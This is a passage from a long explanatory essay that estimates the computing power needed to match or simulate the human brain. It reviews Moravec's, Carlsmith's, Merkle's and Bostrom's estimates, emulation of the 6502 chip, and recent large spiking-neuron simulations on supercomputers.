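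The retina is also not typical brain tissue. It probably learns much less than the cortex, it has fewer connections, and its signals flow mostly in one direction. It also has to be transparent, because light passes through it to reach the receptors. Moravec argued that vision matters so much to survival that evolution had probably packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue, and several retina specialists told Carlsmith that they were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from it. The difference in learning is harder to dismiss, because Moravec's 100 instructions include none for changing synapses.

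Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and ordinary chess programs need about 16,000 instructions per position, so for chess it was equivalent to a computer running about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no independent evidence for that fraction. If the brain's computing power were equivalent to 10^17 instructions per second, the same match would imply an efficiency of about one in 30,000. That is just as believable, because evolution never prepared anyone to play chess, and a person who multiplies two long numbers mentally uses a great deal of brain activity to do what a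 computer does in one operation.

### Networks that predict what the retina sends

Carlsmith calls Moravec's approach the "functional method", which means finding a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, working out how much computing power the machine needs, and scaling up to the whole brain. By 2020 Carlsmith had better models of the retina to work with, because researchers had trained neural networks to predict how ganglion cells respond to natural scenes.

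Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained one of these on salamander retinas in 2019. Its predictions correlated with the recorded responses at more than 0.7, compared with 0.8 for the retina's own reliability. It needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict one cell and hardly more to predict 2,500, because the cells share all but the last layer of the network. Carlsmith divided by 2,500 to get about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^13 for a million cells. Dividing by the 5 to 15 cells in a typical experiment would have given an answer about 200 times higher. A network that Batty and colleagues trained on primate cells in 2017 needs about 10^8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith assumed that it predicts one cell, which gives 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina.

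These figures are 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's. Scaling them up to the whole brain gives an enormous range of estimates, depending on the measure used to compare the brain with the retina.

| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's 10^9 | From the salamander network's 10^13 | From the primate network's 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |
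| Neurons | 10^3–10^4 | 10^12–10^13 | 10^16–10^17 | 10^17–10^18 |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3–10^5 | 4 × 10^12–10^14 | 4 × 10^16–10^18 | 4 × 10^17–10^19 |
| Synapses | 10^5–10^6 | 10^14–10^15 | 10^18–10^19 | 10^19–10^20 |

Part of the gap arises because Moravec estimated what it takes to find edges and motion in an image, whereas the networks predict the responses of particular cells. Carlsmith gives the higher figures little weight, since nobody has shown that networks of this size are necessary and he was unsure how they would scale to a million cells. The networks are also incomplete models of the retina, because they work on black-and-white images no larger than 50 by 50 pixels and do not adapt to changing light.

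For brute-force simulation, though, the networks' job is the more relevant one, because it has to reproduce the signals themselves.

### The visual cortex

Carlsmith's other functional estimate uses the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. By 2020, image-recognition networks could sort photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people. They were also among the best available predictors of activity in the visual cortex, although nobody had designed them for that. In monkeys, one network accounted for about half of the explainable variation in the firing of neurons in V1, the primary visual cortex.

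EfficientNet-B2, a network designed to be economical, needs about 10^9 FLOP to classify an image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so keeping up with them takes 10^10 FLOP/s. To get from there to a whole brain, Carlsmith needed two more numbers:

whole-brain FLOP/s = 10^10 × improvement needed ÷ fraction of the brain doing the task

The improvement is the extra computing power a network would need to recognise images as well as people do. The fraction is the share of the brain's capacity used for the task. For a low estimate, he assumed the network must be ten times larger and the task uses a tenth of the visual cortex, or 0.1 to 1 percent of the brain's neurons. This gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. For a high estimate, he assumed a thousandfold improvement and a hundredth of V1, which gives 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

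He said openly that he had made up both numbers, and wrote that he had pulled the last factor of ten in the thousandfold improvement "out of thin air". People recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of object, and the accuracy of such networks fell by 40 to 45 percentage points or percent, depending on the measure, on one test made of more varied real-world photographs. Another efficient network needs about 300 times as much computation to locate several objects in a picture as naming the picture takes.

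The fraction is even harder to estimate, because the visual cortex has no separate part for naming objects. In mice, the same V1 neurons that respond to images also reflect the animal's movements. In the monkey study, the image accounted for more than 15 percent of the variation in firing in only about half of the V1 neurons. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. It isn't clear that the question has an answer, even one as loose as "at least a millionth".

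For these reasons he gives the functional method less weight than counting synapses and spikes. He takes the visual cortex figures only as weak evidence that his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is not far too low. To get well above 10^17, one would have to assume the network does only about a thousandth of the work needed to match one percent of V1.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

Another approach estimates the most computation the brain's energy supply could support, regardless of what the brain does. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. Suppose a computer resets a memory cell to 0, whether it held a 0 or a 1. The cell could have been in either of two states before the reset but can be in only one afterward, so its entropy, which depends on the number of possible states, falls. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow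 total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the cell loses, and they gain it as heat.

The minimum heat for one bit is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. The brain runs at about 310 kelvin on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second:

energy per bit = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.69 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules

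bits erased per second = 20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21

By one estimate, 40 percent of the brain's energy goes into maintenance instead of signalling. Excluding that energy lowers the upper limit only to about 4 × 10^21.

Turning erased bits into FLOP/s requires a further assumption about how many bits each operation erases:

- If every useful operation erases one bit and one FLOP can stand in for it, the ceiling is 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.
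- Ordinary arithmetic on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and leaves one, so it erases at least 8 bits. The ceiling is then about 10^21.
- Present-day digital circuits discard many intermediate results and erase about 500 bits in an 8-bit multiplication. On that basis the ceiling is about 10^19.

However, the brain does not do floating-point arithmetic, and a computer can in principle calculate while erasing almost nothing. For example, it can make multiplication reversible by keeping one of the inputs so that it can always work backwards. Carlsmith illustrates the problem with a bridge. Suppose each brick needs a pound of mortar, and an old bridge contains 100,000 pounds of mortar. If the bridge is made of brick, 100,000 bricks are enough for a copy, but if it is made of steel, you can infer very little from the amount of mortar about how many bricks would do the same job.

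Closing this gap requires showing that the brain wastes energy, and there is good evidence that it does. A spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the Landauer minimum. One molecule of ATP, the brain's main fuel, releases about 25 kT, or some 36 times the minimum. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do anything as useful as a FLOP. Since the brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 of these molecules per second, that would put the limit below 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Michael Frank, a specialist in reversible computing, thought it possible that some processes in the brain come close to erasing nothing, but he saw no sign that biology does what engineers in his field are trying to do.

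Carlsmith thinks matching the brain is very unlikely to take more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. He also recognises that his best arguments are about how much energy neurons waste, and would work nearly as well without Landauer's principle.

The ceiling does not apply to a simulation of the brain's parts. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for simulating electrical activity plus chemistry is over a thousand times higher than the ceiling without contradicting it. Landauer's principle limits how much information the brain can erase, but a computer may need far more operations than that to calculate how the brain's molecules move.

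### Merkle's estimate from nerve impulses

Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, based an energy estimate on the brain's actual components instead of a theoretical minimum. Many nerve fibres have a fatty insulating sheath with a gap about every millimetre, and an impulse jumps from gap to gap. Each jump discharges and recharges a stretch of membrane, which behaves like a small electrical capacitor. From the membrane's capacitance and a voltage of 0.11 volts, Merkle calculated that a jump uses about 5 × 10^-15 joules. He put the brain's total consumption at 25 watts and allowed 10 for useful work:

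10 ÷ (5 × 10^-15) = 2 × 10^15 jumps per second

One jump uses well over a million times the Landauer minimum, which is why this figure is so much lower than 7 × 10^21.

To convert jumps into synapse operations, Merkle needed the average distance between synapses. He reasoned that a person recognises an image in about 100 milliseconds, during which the signal travels about 100 millimetres. Each synapse delays the signal by about a millisecond, so it crosses at most 100 synapses, or one per millimetre. On this estimate, the brain performs at most about 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second.

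This last step is weak because it follows a single path through the brain. A nerve fibre branches, and one spike can reach thousands of synapses, so there may be many synapse operations for each millimetre travelled. An opposite error partly offsets this. Merkle assigned all 10 watts to carrying impulses, but in a later estimate spikes use only about 17 percent of the energy consumed in grey matter, which contains neurons' cell bodies and most of their synapses.

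He compared the result with two other estimates. Multiplying 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second gave 10^16 operations per second, and scaling up a retina calculation like Moravec's by number of neurons gave 10^12 to 10^14. He concluded that the brain's raw computational power lies between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second. This range mixes estimates for simulating the brain's synapses with estimates for reproducing its function, and a synapse operation is a much smaller unit than the additions he counted for the retina.

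### Measuring communication instead of arithmetic

Merkle's jumps measure how far the brain can carry signals, which some researchers think is a better basis for comparing brains with computers than arithmetic. Large computers often spend much of their time waiting for data from elsewhere in the machine. Grace (2015) suggested in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* that communication may limit the brain too, since the brain devotes a lot of its resources to it.

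AI Impacts used a measure called traversed edges per second, or TEPS. In the standard test, a computer builds a large network of points joined by lines, called edges, and searches through it. Its score is the number of edges it follows each second. Nobody can give a brain this test, but neurons joined by synapses form such a network, and a spike crossing a synapse can count as following an edge. AI Impacts used 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, which gives between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The Sequoia supercomputer held the record in 2015, at 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, so the estimate for the brain ranges from roughly equal to Sequoia to about thirty times higher.

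This is the counting method from the previous section without its most doubtful factor, the number of operations per signal. Omitting that factor lets us compare brains and computers in the same unit, but converting the result to FLOP/s brings the factor back in another form. AI Impacts found that eight leading supercomputers provided about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS, and applying this ratio to the brain gives about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. However, the ratio depends on how those machines were designed, and the brain may balance arithmetic and communication differently.

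Open Philanthropy's summary of Carlsmith's work describes a similar comparison by Christiano, who estimated how much information the brain moves and found that a V100 graphics processor moves more. The full report gives his rough figures, which Carlsmith did not check:

| | V100 | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Short-distance communication, bytes per second | 10^12 | 10^11 |
| Long-distance communication, bytes per second | 3 × 10^11 | 10^9 |
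| Memory | 3 × 10^10 bytes | 10^14–10^15 synapses |

If a machine that is better than the brain at communication is probably at least as good at arithmetic, the brain's computing power is probably no more than that of one V100, or 10^14 FLOP/s. The memory row gives a much higher estimate, because storing one byte per synapse would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together provide 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The argument gives no reason to match the brain on communication rather than memory, though the choice changes the estimate by a factor of 3,000 to 30,000.

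### Carlsmith's overall judgement

Carlsmith combines the four methods, relying most on the counts of synapses and spikes, and thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10 percent. These are personal degrees of confidence, and his training is in philosophy, not neuroscience. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

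He found the arguments for needing less than his main range of 10^13 to 10^17 more persuasive than those for needing more. One argument for needing less comes from recordings of small networks in living brains. The activity of thousands of neurons often follows only about ten underlying variables, perhaps because the brain uses many unreliable cells to represent each quantity. A program could track those variables instead of the individual neurons, once someone had discovered what the variables are and how they change.

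Carlsmith's figure is also an estimate of how much computing power would be enough, so the minimum could be much lower. It applies only if the right software is available. Training a neural network is one way to get such software, but training can take vastly more computation than running the result. One image classifier he cites uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train.

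Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is an estimate of the computing power needed to match what the brain can do, so it does not apply to a brute-force simulation. In 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could perform about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That was about 400 times his figure, but less than half of the 10^18 FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom had estimated for a simulation of spiking neurons.

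## Why ten to a hundred times the brain's computing power

No author derives the factor of ten to a hundred, so any justification has to come from what a project could do with the extra computing power. The extra power could cover the waste of copying neurons instead of doing their job efficiently. It could let the project run the simulated brain faster than a real one, or simulate it in finer detail. It could also make up for research groups rarely getting to use the world's largest computer. Each of these uses can be roughly quantified.

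### Wasted work

Moravec's 10^14 instructions per second allow 1,000 for each neuron, or one for each finely timed pulse a neuron can produce in a second. Moravec wrote that this was "probably not enough to simulate an actual neuron". He meant the figure for efficient programs that imitate what a thousand neurons do together. Someone who doesn't know how to write those programs has to simulate the neurons one by one, and the extra ten to a hundred times the computing power would cover the additional work.

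The size of that difference depends on which simulation estimate we compare with Moravec's. Kurzweil's early estimate of 2 × 10^16 is 200 times Moravec's figure, and Bostrom's estimate of 10^17 is 1,000 times Moravec's.

J. Storrs Hall made a similar comparison in his 2007 book *Beyond AI*. He rated brains and machines by the exponent of ten in their operations per second, so a machine that performs 10^9 operations per second has a rating of 9. To rate a simulation of every neuron, he added 11 for the number of neurons, 4 for the connections of each and 2 for a firing rate of 100 per second. He then subtracted 1 from the total of 17, because all three were maximum values and the brain doesn't run at full capacity. He named the resulting rating of 16 after Kurzweil and called it a conservative baseline, "with every advance made the hard way". His Moravec rating is 13.5, midway between two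 figures from Moravec's books. The difference of 2.5 means that the Kurzweil rating represents about 320 times as much computing power. Hall also included a rating of 11 for the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who insisted that existing computers were already powerful enough. Simulating every neuron would take 100,000 times as much computing power as Minsky's rating represents.

These gaps depend on high firing rates. Even after his discount, Hall's 16 implies that the average neuron fires ten times a second, but the energy evidence suggests one or less. Suppose a program handles 10,000 synapses per neuron, each receiving one spike a second and requiring one operation per spike, and uses Izhikevich's neuron model at 13 operations per millisecond. Each neuron then needs 23,000 operations per second, which is 23 times Moravec's allowance. So a lean simulation wastes a factor of about 20, which is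 within the range of ten to a hundred, and a less economical one wastes a factor of up to 1,000, which is outside it.

The closest thing to a written source for the factor of one hundred is *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023). Byrnes compares two ways of multiplying numbers on a laptop. The processor can multiply them directly in a few clock cycles, or it can do so by simulating a pocket calculator's chip transistor by transistor. By analogy, he divides the computing power needed to simulate neurons by "maybe a factor of 100" to estimate how much is needed to run the brain's learning algorithms sensibly on a computer. He admits that he can't justify the number. Going from an efficient program to a simulation of neurons would mean multiplying by the same factor.

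### Copying a chip transistor by transistor

Old computer chips offer a way to measure this kind of waste, because people have copied them both with and without understanding them. The best-documented case is the 6502 from Carlsmith's comparison, the processor of the Apple II and the Commodore 64, which ran at about a million clock ticks per second. Enthusiasts scanned one through a microscope, traced its wiring and simulated it. The forum discussion *6502 simulated mind uploading for microprocessors* compares this to simulating a brain. One participant said that earlier programmers had to understand how the processor works, whereas the enthusiasts only had to understand how transistors work. According to a graph he cited, this approach takes orders of magnitude less work for the same fidelity, which apparently refers to the programmers' work, as the computer does far more.

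The NESdev Wiki's *6502* describes a program that treats each transistor as a switch and each wire as high, low or floating. Whenever an input changes, the program recalculates the circuit until it stops changing, which takes several passes because transistors conduct in both directions. The first public version, written for web browsers in 2010, ran at about one tick per second. A version in C, a faster language, reached about 1,000 ticks per second, a thousandth of the real chip's speed.

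Carlsmith gets an overhead of a million by assuming that the computer's clock ran at about a billion ticks per second. The NESdev Wiki describes the same computer as "perhaps two million times faster" than the original chip, which would make the overhead two billion. A modern processor does more per tick than a 6502, but the wiki does not explain its figure, so a million is safer.

Better programming and newer processors have since reduced the overhead. An earlier release of Steil's *perfect6502*, an optimised version of the C program, ran at 1/150 of the real chip's speed on a high-end processor from 2014. A later release reached 1/30 on one from 2020. If that processor ran at about 4 billion ticks per second, it used about 120,000 ticks for each simulated one.

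Programmers who understand a machine can imitate it with far less computation. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 million ticks per second. According to an article quoted in Slashdot's *A Quest For the Perfect SNES Emulator*, emulators in the 1990s could play its games on a 25 MHz computer, while accurate emulation may need up to 3 GHz. The less demanding emulators made small mistakes. In the opening of one Zelda game, for example, a spinning emblem finished turning too early because the emulated processor ran over 40 percent too fast.

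| What the program reproduces | Computer's clock ticks per original tick |
|---|---|
| Super Nintendo, well enough to play | 8 |
| Super Nintendo, accurately | up to 1,000 |
| 6502, every transistor, 2020 | about 120,000 |
| 6502, every transistor, 2010 | about 1,000,000 |

An accurate console emulator needs 120 times the computing power of a playable one, even when its programmers know how the console works. Simulating every transistor takes at least a hundred times more than that. If brains were like chips, a hundred times the computing power of an efficient program would be much too little for a brute-force simulation.

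Engineers design chips so that the exact behaviour of a transistor doesn't matter as long as it ends up on or off, and nobody knows whether the details of a neuron matter as little. Carlsmith warns that there is no easy mapping between the parts of a computer and the parts of a brain. He also notes that someone who counts parts without understanding them can choose a level of detail too coarse to work, as well as one finer than necessary.

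The overhead also depends on the hardware. One enthusiast converted most of the 6502's transistor network into logic gates and loaded them onto a reconfigurable chip, whose circuits can be rewired for a particular job. That chip ran at about 50 million ticks per second and reproduced the 6502 at full speed. Because its circuits all work at once, it needed only about 50 ticks for each tick of the 6502.

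The chip simulation also casts doubt on estimates that assume one operation per part. The 6502 has 3,510 transistors, so the 2010 program used about 285 ticks per transistor for every tick it simulated. It had to look up each transistor's connections and repeat its calculations until the circuit settled. A count of synapses and spikes leaves out this kind of overhead, so even a project that starts from a simulation estimate may need extra computing power to run real code.

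### Speed, or more attempts

Extra computing power can also make the simulation run faster, which matters most for a generic brain that has to grow up. Twenty years of experience take 2 years at ten times normal speed and about 73 days at a hundred times. The total computation is the same at any speed, about 6 × 10^25 operations for 20 years at 10^17 operations per simulated second.

The same surplus could instead raise several brains at once. With a hundredfold surplus, a project could choose among these:

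| Brains at once | Speed | Time for one upbringing | Upbringings finished in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 73 days | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 years | 100 |
| 100 | 1 | 20 years | 100 |

The number of upbringings is the same in each row, but the builders learn more from the fastest brain. If a wrong learning rule ruins the first attempt, they find out after 73 days and can change the rule before the next. With a hundred brains growing at normal speed, they have to guess in advance which hundred variations to try and then wait two decades.

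Speed puts more strain on the machine's communications, though. Signals take about a millisecond to cross a synapse, so processors simulating different regions have about that long to exchange spikes. At a hundred times normal speed, they have ten microseconds. Bostrom's suggestion that brain simulations should be easy to divide up, and might even run on volunteers' computers over the internet, might work for separate brains but hardly for one fast brain. A hundred separate brains need more memory, however, because each has its own synapses to store. Moravec observed in 1998 that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second. By that rule, a machine with a hundred times the speed could also hold a hundred brains. Graphics processors no longer follow it. The Nvidia RTX 4090, the gaming card that Byrnes uses as his example, performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. At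 one byte per FLOP/s, it would have about 80,000 gigabytes of memory, but Byrnes's calculation assumes 16.

Only the first successful brain has to go through this upbringing. Bostrom pointed out that later ones could copy its trained synapses. Moravec similarly expected factory computers with perhaps 1,000 times the power of a robot's own processor to do the learning, then copy the results into each robot.

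A copy of an adult brain doesn't need extra computing power for speed, because the original has already done its learning. It could even run at a hundredth of normal speed, on a computer with a hundredth of the estimated power. A ten-minute conversation with it would then take about 17 hours, which is inconvenient but would be enough to show whether the emulation works.

### Room for finer detail

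Extra computing power can also protect against having chosen too coarse a simulation. In the smallest example, cutting Bostrom's time step from 10 milliseconds to 1 would multiply the computing power needed for an unoptimised simulation by ten. He noted that, at the rate computers were then improving, this would delay his upper estimate by only three to five years.

Other refinements need more computing power. The Hodgkin–Huxley neuron model takes about 90 times as many operations per second as Izhikevich's, so using it for every neuron would take up nearly all of a hundredfold margin. Carlsmith reports that in 2005 Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations for each signal at a synapse, mainly for interactions in the dendrites, which raised his estimate from 10^16 to 10^19. The neuroscientist Eric Jonas told Carlsmith that a neuron with active dendrites could conceivably require 10 to 100,000 times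 as much computation as one that simply adds up its inputs.

A rare component can take a lot of computing power if a program has to update it often. Besides the usual chemical synapses, some neurons have electrical ones, which let current flow directly from cell to cell. One of Carlsmith's experts suggested recalculating these at every time step. With 1-millisecond steps, that means 1,000 updates a second, against about one for a chemical synapse. If one synapse in a hundred were electrical, the electrical synapses would need ten times as many updates as all the others combined. Carlsmith's best guess is that electrical synapses would not raise the total much, largely because experts treat their role as minor. But that judgement concerns what matters for performing tasks, so someone copying a brain without understanding how it works can't rely on it as safely.

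A tenfold margin covers a shorter time step, and a hundredfold margin covers one improvement to the neuron model. Neither is close to enough for simulating the brain's chemistry along with its electrical activity, which Sandberg and Bostrom estimate would take ten million times as much computing power as simulating spiking neurons.

### What researchers can afford

The claim that computers exceed the brain's computing power could refer to the fastest machine in the world or to one that a research group can use. In the late 1990s the fastest machines were far more powerful than those available to research groups. The most powerful experimental supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec thought their owners would keep them for physical simulations that had no cheaper substitute. He asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to develop one artificial human when "millions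 of inexpensive original-model humans are available".

Bostrom allowed up to ten years between the first supercomputer with enough power and the time when researchers in general AI could use one like it. If computing power at a given price doubles every 18 months, it grows about a hundredfold in ten years; if it doubles every 12 months, about a thousandfold. So when an ordinary AI group has a machine that matches the brain, the record machine exceeds the brain by a hundred to a thousand times. Of the four reasons, this is the only one for which published assumptions lead directly to a factor of a hundred, but the group doing the work can't use the extra power.

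The cost of the hardware also depends heavily on which estimate is used. In 1997 the US government ordered a computer capable of 3 × 10^12 operations per second for $94 million. At that price, Moravec's 10^14 would have cost about $3 billion and Bostrom's 10^17 about $3 trillion. Graphics processors later lowered both costs. In the Foresight Institute's *Early retirement*, Hall put the cost at $2,500 for each 10^12 operations per second. He guessed that human-level thought needs 10^13 to 10^14, so the hardware would cost between $25,000 and $250,000. At the same price, a machine with his Kurzweil rating of 16, meaning 10^16 operations per second, would have cost $25 million.

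In 2020 there was still a large gap between the record machine and what $1 million could buy. Carlsmith puts the price of a V100 graphics processor at about $10,000, so $1 million would have bought a hundred, with a combined 10^16 FLOP/s. Fugaku, the record machine, had 40 times as much. A group with that budget would still have been justified in waiting for the record to reach ten to a hundred times the group's target.

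### Combining the reasons

These factors multiply because each applies to a workload that the others have enlarged. A simulation that does 1,000 times the necessary work and runs at ten times normal speed needs 10,000 times the computing power. If it also uses ten times as many time steps, it needs 100,000 times the computing power.

surplus needed = wasted work × speed × added detail × price gap

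Suppose a group wants to raise a generic brain of simple simulated neurons at ten times normal speed, in steps of one millisecond, on its own computer. The machine it needs is the same whichever published estimate it starts from, but the surplus is not:

| Starting estimate | Wasted work | Speed | Added detail | Surplus needed | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 10^14 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 100,000 | 10^19 |
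| Bostrom, 10^17 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 10^19 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 10^18 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10^19 |

The second and third rows leave out wasted work because their estimates already count every neuron. The third also leaves out added detail because its estimate is for millisecond steps. If the group has to wait until it can afford such a machine, and lags behind the record by a factor of a hundred, the record will have reached 10^21 by the time the group can start.

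Ten to a hundred times the estimated computing power is therefore reasonable for someone who starts from a simulation estimate and wants some speed and a finer time step. Someone copying an adult brain at normal speed, on a machine they already own, needs no surplus. If the starting point is a functional estimate such as Moravec's, the multiple must be far more than a hundred, unless the simulation is very simple and speed doesn't matter.

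### Whether shortcuts come before or after a whole brain

Bostrom thought researchers would probably find a way to avoid the wasted work before the first brain is simulated. If they can simulate an idealised neuron and know the brain's wiring well enough to connect the neurons correctly, they should also know enough to replace modules of a thousand neurons with something that needs less computation. He suspected that the computation required could then fall all the way to Moravec's 1,000 instructions per neuron. But the first simulated brain benefits only if researchers can build the modules "without first building a whole brain".

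One reason to hope that the shortcuts come first is that a thousand neurons are a small enough group to study separately. Moravec also noted that the human genome contains only a few billion bits, too few to specify 100 billion neurons individually, so the brain must consist largely of regular structures. A good replacement for one group might therefore work in many places. Building it might not require understanding how the group works. Beniaguev and colleagues trained a network to imitate one detailed model neuron, and the same method could in principle imitate a simulated group of a thousand.

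The 6502 microprocessor is a reason for doubt, because people had a complete working copy and still struggled to learn from it. In *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2016) treated the simulated chip as an animal and three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, as its behaviour. They could read the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor. In one experiment, they disabled transistors to see which games would still run, much as neuroscientists study patients or animals with damaged brains. According to Communications of the ACM, all three games depended on 1,560 of the 3,510 transistors, two games depended on another 200, and a single game depended on another 186. No transistor defined a particular game, and the experiment didn't reveal the algorithms the chip was running. Jonas and Kording concluded that standard neuroscience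 methods found interesting structure in the data but did not meaningfully describe how the chip processes information.

Byrnes is more optimistic about what would happen after a success. He lists an unnecessarily detailed brain simulation among the ways human-level AI might need far more hardware than he expects, but gives it little weight. He thinks that within about three years somebody would work out which part of the system was needed and discard the rest. Engineers with a working simulation could remove details one at a time and keep the changes that did no harm, without having to explain how the whole system works. But they would need the working simulation first, so a brute-force project should still plan for the full computing power its first success would require.

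### Whether the brain is already efficient

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, disputes the idea that understanding the brain would greatly reduce the computing power needed. He argues that for the kinds of thinking brains evolved to do, the brain's energy use is already within about a factor of ten of the best that physics allows. He attributes much of the brain's advantage to where it stores information. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Cannell observes that graphics processors of 2022 could perform up to 10^15 simple operations per second but fetch only about 10^12 bytes per second from memory. A synapse both stores information and computes with it, so the brain doesn't have to move the data. On this view, a program couldn't do everything the brain does with a thousandth of the resources.

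One reply is that the brain could use energy efficiently and still do more computation than its tasks require. People are far worse at arithmetic than a processor, however efficient their neurons are, and other tasks may turn out the same way once someone finds the right algorithm. Cannell answers that ordinary computers were always good at arithmetic, and that the real question is about the things brains do well. His critics object that this rules out counterexamples by definition, since a task would stop counting as a test once someone found an efficient program for it. Neither side can prove its case, because nobody can show that an undiscovered algorithm doesn't exist.

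Carlsmith lists reasons to expect that the brain's design is far from ideal for a computer. The brain had to fit into a skull, run on little energy, be encoded in a small genome and be built from slow, unreliable cells, and evolution could never start again from scratch. Byrnes gives the example of the cerebellum, which he thinks exists largely to compensate for how slowly neurons send signals, a problem that computers don't have. He expects that leaving out functions such as smell would reduce the computing power needed only modestly, perhaps by a factor of two. He sees a bigger question in whether neurons or silicon chips are better suited to running the brain's algorithm, and thinks one might be far better than the other.

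Byrnes and Cannell also disagree about memory. Byrnes estimated that an adult brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of knowledge, or a thousandth of a bit each. That much data would fit on one graphics card. Cannell thinks training a human-level AI would take about 1,000 graphics cards because of the memory involved, and he objected that compressing the brain's memory so heavily would increase the computation needed.

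Byrnes replied with a rough comparison to GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Suppose a tenth of the cortex does work similar to GPT-3's and takes 0.3 seconds per thought. At 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole cortex, each thought requires 3 × 10^12 FLOP. Running GPT-3 once and updating it uses about 3 × 10^11 FLOP, a tenth as much, although its memory is compressed. The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that the two do equivalent work. In 2024 Byrnes raised his memory limit tenfold after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised thousands of books almost word for word.

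For brute-force simulation, the dispute affects the starting figure more than the total computing power required. If Cannell is right, an efficient program needs nearly as much computing power as the brain's own hardware provides, so functional estimates like Moravec's are too low and the factor for wasted work shrinks. The simulation would still need just as much computing power. Cannell has said that emulating a brain could take arbitrarily more computing power than the brain has, depending on how closely the emulation follows the original.

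## Measurements from the largest brain simulations

Researchers have simulated large networks of neurons on supercomputers since the 2000s, and two Chinese groups have now simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain. We can check the earlier estimates against these simulations, which show how much of a computer's rated speed a brain simulation can use and how a full-sized network behaves.

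### How a spiking simulation runs

Nearly all the largest runs use spiking models. The usual choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, whose voltage rises or falls with each input and drifts back towards a resting level in between. After firing, the neuron resets and stays silent for a moment. The programmers divide the neurons among thousands of processors, and the program repeats the same cycle for every millisecond, or tenth of a millisecond, of brain time:

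1. Each processor updates the voltages of its own neurons and records which of them have fired.
2. It sends a message about each spike to the processors that hold the receiving neurons.
3. Those processors look up the synapses that the spike reaches and, after the right delay, add their strengths to the receiving neurons' inputs.
4. If the model includes learning, the program also adjusts the strengths of the synapses.

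In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) describe how spikes travel between graphics processors (GPUs) in their program, NEST GPU. Each GPU keeps a stand-in for every outside neuron that connects to one of its own. When a neuron fires, its GPU looks up which other GPUs hold a stand-in for it and sends each a single number. The receiving GPU uses that number to find the stand-in and handles the spike as if one of its own neurons had fired. A neuron with thousands of synapses therefore sends one message per receiving GPU instead of one per synapse.

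### Why memory and communication run out first

The program has to store at least three things about each synapse: which neuron it leads to, how strong it is, and how long a spike takes to arrive. If these fit into 10 bytes, 10^14 synapses need 10^15 bytes, or one petabyte. Working programs need more. Golosio and colleagues put 2.53 billion synapses on a GPU with 64 gigabytes of memory, which leaves about 25 bytes per synapse for everything the program stores:

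10^14 synapses × 25 bytes = 2.5 × 10^15 bytes

Simulating the whole network takes far more hardware for memory than for arithmetic. At one spike a second and one operation per spike, the network needs 10^14 operations per second, which a single V100 could perform. Reading a 10-byte record for every spike would take 1,000 V100s, each with a memory speed of about 10^12 bytes per second, and holding 2.5 petabytes would take about 80,000.

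Sending the spikes is also slow because the messages are small. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured the traffic in a human-sized simulation on nearly 300,000 processes (separately running copies of the program). On average, each process had to send messages to about 19,000 others, and each message contained 357 bytes. Supercomputer networks approach full speed only with messages of several thousand bytes, so messages this small would use about 4 percent of a link's capacity.

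To fix this, they bundled messages going in the same direction and passed them through intermediate processors. They also made use of the brain's delays. A spike in their model takes 76 time steps on average to reach its target, so the program can send most spikes early, while the processors do other work. Compared with standard communication software, this improved the whole program's performance by 59 to 262 percent without changing the model.

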